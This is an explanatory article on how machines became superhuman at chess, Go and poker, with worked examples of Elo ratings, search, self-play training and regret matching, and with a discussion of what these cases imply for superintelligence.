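# What superhuman performance at chess, Go, poker, Diplomacy and protein folding shows about superintelligence

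## What is claimed from these cases, and what do "narrow" and "superhuman" mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, so arguments about it draw on tasks at which machines have already overtaken people or come close. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals at the East Asian board game Go, by four games to one. Other programs have beaten professionals at poker and competed well against people at Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and break promises. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids far more accurately than earlier methods.

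### The dispute

Skeptics point out that machines surpassed people at chess almost thirty years ago and the world barely changed. The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, notes that the chess app on his phone plays at grandmaster level, yet more people play chess than ever and the world championship between human players draws bigger crowds than it used to. A post on the blog Windows on Theory gives an older example, the people NASA employed as "computers" to do calculations until the 1960s. A ten-dollar calculator now does that job better than any person, but calculators never led people to fear a takeover.

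Defenders of the idea argue that we should expect broader superiority, because wherever people seriously tried to build a machine for such a task, the machine passed the best human and kept improving. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), makes a more careful version of this argument. Its "no human ceiling" assumption is that progress at a task will not stop when AI matches the most capable person. The paper argues that machines are already superhuman at several well-defined tasks, including chess, Go and protein structure prediction, that the list should grow as AI systems become more general, and that there seems to be no principled reason for progress to stop at the human level.

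The famous cases support only part of this argument. They prove that human ability is not a natural limit on those particular tasks. The evidence for growing generality comes from other systems, the language models from GPT-3 to OpenAI's o1. The DeepMind researchers looked for a reason why progress would stop and found none, but they call that evidence "somewhat anecdotal".

The journalist Timothy B. Lee separates a weak thesis from a strong one in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. The weak thesis is that AI will eventually be superhuman at most or all cognitive tasks. The strong thesis is that a single AI will master a wide range of tasks so fast that it can take over the world. Lee thinks the weak thesis may well be true but rejects the strong one. Disagreement with skeptics like him is therefore often more about the consequences of machines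 outperforming people than about whether they can.

### The terms

A narrow system is an AI built and trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The glossary in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives chess programs and AlphaFold as examples. A general-purpose model, today usually a large language model, can attempt many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. These terms describe a system's breadth, not its quality. Early language models were broad but mediocre, while chess engines, which are programs that play or analyze chess, are superb at it and can do nothing else. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a legal chess move even with the board in full view of its camera.

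"Superhuman" here means reliably better than the best people at a stated task under stated conditions. When a claim omits the task or the conditions, the word suggests far more than anyone has measured, which is one reason skeptics accuse defenders of equivocating. Calling a system superhuman also requires a known human best. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting tournament about new ventures in which leading language models clearly outperformed experienced human evaluators. The paper raises the question of whether strategy has had its "chess moment" but does not conclude that it has. Kasparov was the undisputed best human chess player, but nobody knows who the world's best strategic evaluator is or how to find out.

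Whether "superhuman" performance is impressive depends on how good people are at the task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that even Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, is clearly not good at chess by the standard of computers, and that writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. Evolution shaped people to see, move and plan in the physical world, not to play chess. If people were always weak at chess, then surpassing them at it is little evidence about how machines will do at tasks where people are strong. But the same point also suggests that nothing about the human level gives machines a reason to stop there.

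Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much they require. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term standard, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require more. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. They exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo by name because each is superhuman in a single domain.

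People read general intelligence into a chess result because, in humans, strength at one hard mental task often goes with strength at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss the same habit with IQ tests. A high score may indicate wider abilities in a human, but that correlation is specific to humans and does not extend to language models. In a passage that Lee quotes, Bostrom similarly observes that a special-purpose algorithm was enough for great chess, though one might have expected it to require abstract concepts and flexible plans. Unlike skeptics, he then speculates that some surprisingly simple algorithm might also be enough for general reasoning.

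### The "Levels of AGI" ranking

The best-known attempt to separate breadth from quality is the "Levels of AGI" scheme, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed in *Position*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. The scheme is a grid whose rows rank performance against people, and from Level 2 upward those people are adults who have the skill in question. Its columns distinguish systems for a clearly scoped task from systems for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid below omits the bottom row, Level 0, which is for software that is not AI.

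| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
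| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this cell is superintelligence) |

Stockfish is a leading chess engine. AlphaZero, a DeepMind successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Both share a row with superintelligence, but that does not put them one step away from it. To move from the narrow column to the general one, a system must meet the same standard on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks those are or what share of them a system must pass.

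They also call their placements approximate, and other researchers sometimes disagree with them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* counts Deep Blue as superhuman, while the grid puts it and AlphaGo a level lower, presumably because each lost a game in its famous match. The general column has become outdated fastest. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues wrote that current models were already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as AGI.

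### Four questions

"Superhuman at chess" can refer to findings about four different things: how large the machine's margin over humans is, how far that margin holds when the conditions change, whether superiority at one task spreads to others or compounds, and what that superiority gives its owner in the world. Each has to be established separately.

For chess and Go the usual measure of margin is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that goes up with wins and down with losses. Only the gap between two ratings matters. If a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0, a player's expected score per game is

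expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. Equal players have a gap of 0 and an expected score of 0.5. With a gap of 400 points the exponent is −1, and since 10^(−1) is 0.1, the stronger player expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91. That leaves about 0.09 for the weaker player, a ratio of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten, so a gap of 800 gives a hundred to one and an expected score of about 0.99.

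*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* applies the formula to the top engine rating of 2024, 3643, and to Carlsen's peak of 2882. The gap of 761 points gives an expected score of 98.8%. The paper calls this a win rate, but one loss in about 80 games would produce the same score, and so would one draw in about 40. The figure is also an extrapolation, because the engine earned its rating against other engines and Carlsen earned his against people, two largely separate pools of players. The engine is clearly stronger, and only the last decimal places are in doubt. Near the top, an engine can gain hundreds of points while its results against people hardly change, because its expected score is already close to 100%.

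A chess rating summarizes ordinary games from the standard starting position, so an engine rated far above any person can still have odd weaknesses in other positions. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish easily beats people even though it does not understand every position better than every person. One way to test the size of an engine's advantage is to give the weaker side a head start, called a handicap. The same post mentions that in November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top grandmasters, after starting two pawns down. That is a stronger result than a win on even terms, but it does not show how large a handicap would be too large.

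Whether a program's skill spreads to other tasks is a separate question from whether its method does. Deep Blue's skill at chess never became skill at anything else. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argues in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that methods have spread further. He connects AlphaGo's methods to AlphaFold and to systems that prove mathematical theorems, but concedes that his company's scientific models are "highly specialized".

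A bolder claim is that gains in machine intelligence would compound. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy raises the possibility that designing machines is like chess, in that each equal gain in performance takes a larger increase in the machine's resources than the last. If so, there would be no explosion, and machine intelligence would grow at barely more than a constant rate.

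How much the owner gains is a question of power, the ability to change the world as one wants, which is distinct from skill at a task. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to illustrate the difference. Under the heading "superintelligence is not omnipotence", it offers to bet life savings that AlphaZero would beat all the world's grandmasters even if they conferred and made one move a day, though nobody has run this experiment. Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, agree that it would not be omnipotent. How far chess misleads here depends partly on how many important tasks resemble it, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the essay "AI as Normal Technology", thinks most do not.

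### How the five tasks differ

In a game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, both players can see everything about the position, while in a game of hidden information, such as poker, each player knows facts that the others cannot see. Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. Lee describes a simple example, a chess program he wrote with two fellow students in 2001. It listed every possible sequence of four moves, scored the final positions by counting pieces, and worked backward to the best move, assuming that each side would choose well. According to *Learning to Play*, Plaat's (2020) textbook on game-playing programs, Alan Turing proposed combining search with a scoring function in 1952, and Deep Blue still used that combination. Self-play is training in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaGo did over hundreds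 of thousands of games after first training on human experts' games.

Chess and Go suit these techniques about as well as any task could. They involve no chance or hidden information, their rules are exact, and a program can play itself as often as its computers allow, with a definite result each time. Poker adds chance and hidden cards, so a good decision can lose money, and a player has to think about what the opponent might be holding. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves all at once. Even a player who calculates well won't get far without persuading others to become allies.

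Protein structure prediction has no opponent, so a program cannot discover the right answers by playing against itself. People must first measure real proteins in a laboratory. But as in the four games, there is an agreed way to tell whether an answer was good, which much human work lacks.

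## How did machines pass people at chess and Go, and by how much?

Machines overtook people at chess mainly by calculating more. At Go, calculation was not enough, and programs passed the best professionals only by using neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of numbers that are adjusted by training on examples. Chess engines now use neural networks too.

### How a chess engine chooses a move

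In 2001, Timothy B. Lee and his fellow students wrote a program that had the two main parts of a chess engine, a search and a scoring function, but it had too many sequences of moves to check. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million (35^4) possible sequences of four moves, two by each side. Each further move multiplies the total by roughly 35.

Most of those sequences cannot affect the choice, and a good engine skips them. Suppose it has calculated that move A leaves it a pawn ahead against the best reply. If the first reply it examines to move B loses it a knight, it can drop B without checking the others, because the opponent already has a reply that makes B worse than A. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, finds a move as good as a full search would. In the ideal case, where the engine examines the best moves first, pruning cuts the 1.5 million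 sequences to about 2,450. Because the best moves aren't known in advance, the engine runs a shallow search first and uses the result to sort the moves for a deeper one.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish scored positions. It measured features such as the value of the pieces, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. People chose the features and tuned the weights, partly by hand and partly with automatic tests.

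A score of this kind is misleading in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after a queen has taken a pawn, the engine counts the extra pawn but misses that the opponent is about to take the queen. So the engine plays out the captures before scoring the position. Engines also take shortcuts that are less safe than alpha-beta pruning. One assumes that making a move is better than passing, which is nearly always true in chess but fails in certain endgames. At the start of a game, Stockfish chose its moves from a prepared book, and once six or fewer pieces remained, it looked up the perfect move in a table.

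### Deep Blue and the neural Stockfish

Deep Blue had most of these components, and special chips that let it examine about 200 million positions a second. It played Kasparov in February 1996, winning the first game but losing the match 4–2. In May 1997 an improved version won the rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. That score corresponds to an Elo gap of only 58 points, and six games are far too few to establish a gap that small. If Kasparov had won the last game instead of losing it, he would have won the match by the same score.

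AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of superhuman chess to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on a rating list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association. That was higher than Kasparov's 2851, the human record at the time, and the 2882 that Carlsen reached in 2014.

Until 2020, Stockfish judged positions by concepts that people had chosen. That August, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced an alternative, a small neural network that had learned from the engine's own scores for millions of positions. Those scores came from looking several moves ahead, so the network could estimate what a search would find without doing the search. A typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine recalculates only part of the network, which is fast enough for an ordinary processor.

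The developers tested the network against the old scoring function in 60,000 fast games. It won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points, and it gained 89 points in a further 40,000 slower games. It made these gains even though it took longer to compute than the old formula. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reported that the new engine examined half as many positions per second. The engine still used alpha-beta search. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported a gain of about 130 points for the first official release with the network. The Stockfish team removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether in version 16.1.

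### How AlphaGo and its successors search

This approach worked poorly in Go for decades. A position has around 250 legal moves, and nobody found a good formula for scoring positions, because all stones are alike and a stone's value depends on the pattern around it. Plaat recounts that in 2006 programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines and skips others. This looked wrong to researchers who had learned that a program must check every move, but it worked much better in Go. Programs then stalled for years at about the level of a strong amateur. Most specialists thought neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate to help.

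AlphaGo added two networks to the tree search. A policy network, which learned from human games and then from self-play, proposed moves, and a value network estimated who would win from each position. AlphaGo also judged a position by playing fast games from it to the end and recording who won.

DeepMind simplified the design in AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented in 2017. A single network takes in the board and gives both a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner. The fast games are gone. At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of

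Q + U, where U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the probability the network gave the move before any search, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total number of tries for all moves in the position. Q is the average estimate from those n tries, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The constant c sets how readily the search explores. Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far, and U is high for moves that the network rated as probable but the search has tried only a few times.

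As a made-up example of one step, suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries from a position, so √N is 10.

| Move | P | n | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.07 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.20 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.2 × 10 / 21 = 0.10 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 × 10 / 1 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

The search tries B next, although the network ranked A higher. It plays B on its internal board and applies the same rule to the opponent's replies and the moves that follow, until it reaches a position it has not seen before. The network estimates who will win from there, and the search includes that estimate in the average for every move along the path. The search passes over C for now, but C's U grows with the total number of tries. At about 150 tries it reaches 0.61, which will probably be enough for the search to try C. In training, AlphaGo Zero repeated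 this procedure 1,600 times per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. In serious games, it then played the move with the most tries.

### How self-play trains the network

AlphaGo Zero began with random play and no human games. For each position in a game against itself, it stored the share of tries that the search had given each move, written π, and the eventual winner, written z (+1 or −1). Training then adjusted the network to make the following quantity as small as possible, apart from a minor term that keeps its internal numbers from growing too large:

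(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the network's estimate of the winner, and p is the probability it gave each move. The squared term is large when the network was wrong about who would win. The sum over all moves makes the total large when the network gave a low probability to moves the search favored.

This kind of training improves the program because the search usually finds better moves than the network proposes alone. Copying the search's move choices into the network improves its first guesses, and the next search starts from those. The AlphaGo Zero team measured how much the search contributes. With five seconds per move, the full program was rated 5,185 on DeepMind's scale. The same network without lookahead, playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015.

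The team also trained an identical network on human games. It became better than the self-taught one at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training, so learning to play like people turned out to be a handicap. AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard corner sequences on its own and later preferred variations that no professional had known. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn in their first lessons.

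### The Go matches

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 ran on 48 of Google's special-purpose AI chips. A successor called Master, which needed four, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. In May it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), by three games to none.

Master's 60 straight online wins are better evidence of its margin over professionals than either of the famous matches. A player who wins 95% of games would win 60 in a row only about once in 22 attempts, so Master's true winning rate was probably higher, which would mean a gap of more than 500 Elo points. But these were fast games, and professionals play better with hours to think.

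After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two-hour time limit as in that match. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and beat Master 89–11. Its final rating was 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. The Elo formula predicts a score of 87% for a 327-point lead, close to the actual 89%.

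If Lee Sedol was no stronger than the program that beat him, these numbers imply that he would win fewer than one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero. That estimate shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from a chain of games between programs, most of them closely related, and nobody has checked it with games against people.

### AlphaZero and KataGo

For AlphaZero, DeepMind removed the remaining Go-specific features from the method and trained a separate copy for each game, using almost all the same settings. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported its first chess match, against Stockfish, in December 2017. Each side had one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, 25 as White and 3 as Black, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers objected that the fixed minute per move and a small memory allowance had held Stockfish back.

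DeepMind answered with a bigger match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the kind of hardware used in engine championships. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. That is a score of 57%, or a lead of about 52 Elo points, where the first match had suggested 100. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. It was clearly better than Stockfish, but its lead was small compared with the lead both had over people.

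AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. In 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggested that neural networks work better with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero used, than with alpha-beta search, which Stockfish used. They reasoned that a network sometimes misjudges a position badly, and that averaging over many positions cancels such errors, whereas alpha-beta can carry the worst of them up to the final decision. The argument was reasonable, but in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to its alpha-beta search and the program became much stronger.

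The two lines of development have since merged. For version 18, released in January 2026, the Stockfish team trained its network on over 100 billion positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open engine built on AlphaZero's method. Today's Stockfish is very probably stronger than the 2018 version of AlphaZero, but DeepMind never released AlphaZero for others to test.

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, so professional Go players today study with KataGo, a free and open engine. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo learns by AlphaZero's method with about 50 times less computation than comparable programs. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, while ELF had needed thousands of processors for two weeks. Part of this efficiency comes from training the network to make extra predictions, such as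 which player will own each point of the board at the end. These predictions aren't used to choose moves, but they give the network more to learn from in every game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes KataGo as the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the best living professionals, played a match against it.

### How large the margin is today

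The best chess engines now have ratings of roughly 3700 to 3900, depending on who tests them. An engine rated 3700 is 818 points above Carlsen's record of 2882, which gives it an expected score of about 0.991 per game against a player at that level. Carlsen's rating has since fallen slightly. *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026) lists it as 2840 in May 2026, and ChessTV's *Top 10 Chess Players in the World (August 2026)* (2026) lists it as 2823, still the highest in the world.

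Volunteers produce the engine ratings by running many games between programs. One group, CEGT, rated Stockfish 17.1 at about 3683 in the summer of 2025. Another, CCRL (2026), rated the same version at 3792 in its list for fast games, which is based on almost two million games. The tester Stefan Pohl anchors his scale by setting Stockfish 19, the latest major version, at 3905.

| List | Engine | Rating | Gap to 2882 | Expected score |
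|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEGT, 2025 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3683 | 801 | 0.990 |
| CCRL, fast games, May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | 910 | 0.995 |
| Pohl, November 2026 | Stockfish 19 | 3905 | 1,023 | 0.997 |

These expected scores are less exact than they look, because engines and people earn their ratings in separate pools. Adding 200 points to every engine on a list would change every comparison with Carlsen without changing any prediction for a game between two engines. Only regular games between engines and people could put both sets of ratings on one scale, and strong players rarely play such games now. Pohl (2026) warns that there have been no human or "realistic" Elo numbers in engine chess since engines became superhuman, and he calls his own unit "Celo", for computer Elo.

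An engine's rating also depends on which games it plays. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 3829 for one kind of shuffled starting position and at 4093 for another, but changing the starting position does not make the engine 264 points stronger against people.

The Stockfish team describes version 18 as stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware. But a claim that an engine is "a thousand points better than Carlsen" depends mostly on how the testers set their rating scale.

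### How long machines took to cross the human range

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, wanted to know how long machines take to go from playing like a weak human to playing like the best. If the human range is narrow compared with the range of possible ability, a machine should cross it quickly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, so a machine that reached the ordinary level might reach Einstein's almost at once.

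By 1957 a chess program could play at about 800 Elo, the level of a beginner, and programs took another 49 years to reach the top of the human range. The early figure is shaky because it comes from an unsourced diagram in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but an error of a few years would hardly change the length of that gap.

The top chess program's rating rose from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year. It then rose an average of 47 points a year to reach the 3558 that AI Impacts gives for July 2020. On these figures, machines improved at about the same rate before and after passing the best people. Progress on the Swedish list has been slower since. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports a new leader at 3610, only 52 points higher after almost three years.

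Go programs also took decades to pass people, but the end was abrupt. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human skill, from some time before 1987 to 2017. Scott Alexander recalls in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* that the best Go program of 1997 won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. No program had beaten a professional on even terms as of September 2015, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol six months later.

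Alexander had believed Yudkowsky's argument and found Grace's data hard to reconcile with it. He considers several explanations. The brain may be so badly suited to chess that a weak human player is close to the worst possible player, so even a poor program starts within the human range. But this did not seem to fit driving, which is closer to what brains evolved for, because the self-driving cars of the time also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. A machine may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which would keep its average within the human range for a long time. Or the human range may really be wide. He leans uneasily toward this last explanation.

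The contrast between the two games matters more for forecasting than any of these explanations. Chess programs improved through faster computers and many small refinements, so extending the trend in 1985 would have given a fairly good forecast. Go programs went from below professional level to above it when a new method arrived, which no one could have predicted from the earlier trend. Plaat writes that experts in computer games had expected grandmaster-level Go to be at least ten years away.

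Confident predictions about computer chess had been wrong in both directions. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and they were off by about 30 years. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within a decade, and he won the bet. This gave people good reason to listen to him in 1996, when he predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Deep Blue won the first game, and fifteen months later it won the rematch.

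A single training run can cross the range of human skill much faster than a research field does. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was chasing captures like a beginner, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaZero went from random chess moves to passing Stockfish in four hours, crossing the whole range of human skill on the way. That run required 5,000 special-purpose chips to generate the games and a method that had taken researchers decades to find.

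## What does it mean to be superhuman at poker, where luck decides many hands?

A beginner with good cards can beat the best poker player in any single hand, so superhuman play has to be judged by average results over many thousands of hands. Researchers settled on no-limit Texas hold'em as the main test. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in stages. Between stages the players may bet any amount they have, and a player who refuses to match a bet folds and gives up the pot. Researchers measure results in units of the big blind, a bet that one player must make before the cards are dealt. In the two-player game, someone who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds a hand. Professionals consider a gain of 0.05 a hand sizable.

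### Why hidden cards defeat ordinary search

A chess engine can give a fixed score to each position at the end of its search. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, use rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when moves are hidden. Suppose a program chooses first, conceals its choice, and looks one move ahead, assuming that a good opponent will pick each reply a third of the time. Rock, Paper and Scissors then all score zero, so playing Rock every time looks as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who notices will play Paper every time. Rock's score of zero is correct only if the program doesn't always play Rock.

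Betting in poker has the same problem. A player who bets only with excellent hands will win very little with them, because opponents will fold whenever that player bets. So the player must sometimes bluff, and the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs.

Suppose the pot holds 1 big blind and a player bets 1 more in the last round, either with a sure winner or as a bluff. The opponent must risk 1 to win 2. If a share b of these bets are bluffs, calling earns the opponent an average of 2b − (1 − b), or 3b − 1, while folding earns nothing. The two are equal when b is 1/3, or one bluff for every two strong hands. The opponent should always call if the player bluffs more often than that, and always fold if the player bluffs less often.

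### Equilibrium play and its price

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is one that will not lose on average to any opponent, provided the players take turns in each seat. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to pick each move at random with equal probability, and a player who does this will not win on average either. In poker, an equilibrium player can win on average, because opponents make mistakes that lose them money even against someone who is not trying to exploit them.

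Safe play does not earn the most against a weak opponent. In the bluffing example, the balanced player earns an average of 1 big blind whether the opponent always calls or always folds. A player who never bluffs earns an average of 1.33 against an opponent who always calls, but only 0.67 if the opponent notices and starts folding.

The programs that beat professionals mostly played to be hard to exploit. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that trying to exploit an opponent usually makes a player exploitable too. They add in their later paper that the known methods for learning an opponent's weaknesses need too many hands to compete with people. "Superhuman" therefore means that these programs beat experts, not that they would win more money from amateurs than a good professional would, which none of their matches tested.

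### Regret matching

Programs find approximate equilibria by a simple rule called regret matching. After each round, the player works out what every action would have earned, subtracts what it actually earned, and adds the difference to a running total for that action. This total is the action's regret, R. In the next round,

probability of an action = R⁺ / (sum of R⁺ over all actions)

where R⁺ is the regret if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If no regret is positive, the player chooses at random with equal probabilities.

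Here are three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, in which a win counts +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In the first round, the player loses with Rock against Paper. Paper would have tied, scoring 1 more, and Scissors would have won, scoring 2 more.

| Round | Player | Opponent | Regret: Rock | Regret: Paper | Regret: Scissors | Next probabilities (R, P, S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
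| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The player reaches the equilibrium after three rounds only because this opponent happened to play each move once. The next round will push the probabilities away again, but the average strategy settles down over many rounds. If both players use the rule, their average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Neither could then have done noticeably better by always playing one action against the other's average strategy, so their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

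Counterfactual regret minimization applies this rule to every decision in poker. The program plays simulated hands against itself. After each hand, it calculates what the other actions would have earned, which it can do because it has both players' strategies. It compares each action with the average result of its current mix of actions, whereas the example above used the result of a single move.

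Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^160 decision points, far too many for a program to keep a separate regret total for each. Early programs solved a smaller game in which they treated similar hands as identical and rounded off the bets. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that one such program, Claudico, lost to professionals by 0.091 big blinds a hand in 2015. It also reports a test in which four other programs of this kind played an opponent that knew their strategies. Each lost more than 3 big blinds a hand, at least four times what it would have lost by folding every time.

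### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

Three programs overcame this between 2016 and 2019.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Average win, big blinds a hand | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (two players) | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 0.492 | More than 4 standard errors above zero |
| Libratus (two players) | 4 specialists | 120,000 | 0.147 | p = 0.0002 |
| Pluribus (six players) | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 0.048, adjusted for luck | p = 0.028, one-tailed |

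A p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the program had no real advantage.

DeepStack made search work for poker by making the scores depend on the players' strategies. At each decision it looks a few actions ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate what every possible private hand is worth, given how likely each player is to hold each hand. Generating the network's training examples took more than 175 years of processor time, spread over thousands of processors, but the program needed only one consumer graphics card to play.

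DeepStack beat professional players by a huge margin, but they were not the best available. The team recruited them through the International Federation of Poker and offered prizes only to the top three. Just 11 finished the 3,000 hands the team had asked for. Brown and Sandholm object that the players did not specialize in the two-player game.

In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played four leading specialists over 20 days for a prize pool of $200,000 and finished ahead of each of them. It used a precomputed strategy early in a hand and calculated a more detailed one as the hand went on. The specialists looked for bet sizes that it handled badly, and each night the program computed better responses to the sizes they had used most. Libratus relied on Bridges, a system at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, for all this, as PSC's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science*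 (2017) reports.

Pluribus was far cheaper. Brown and Sandholm computed its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, which would cost about $144 at cloud prices. Facebook AI, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon, put the win rate at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. But the evidence for Pluribus is the weakest of the three. The standard error was 0.025 big blinds, so a 95% interval around the win rate runs from about −0.001 to 0.097, and a two-tailed test would have just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second experiment strengthens the evidence. Two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and together lost 0.032 big blinds a hand (p = 0.014), though Ferguson's own loss was small enough that it could have been luck.

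### Why a sixth player spoils the guarantee

With more than two players, even a perfectly computed equilibrium no longer protects the player who uses it. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several players each pick a point on a ring and try to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks a position from a different equilibrium, the players will probably end up unevenly spaced, and some could have done better by choosing another point. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players can choose equilibria separately and their strategies will still form an equilibrium.

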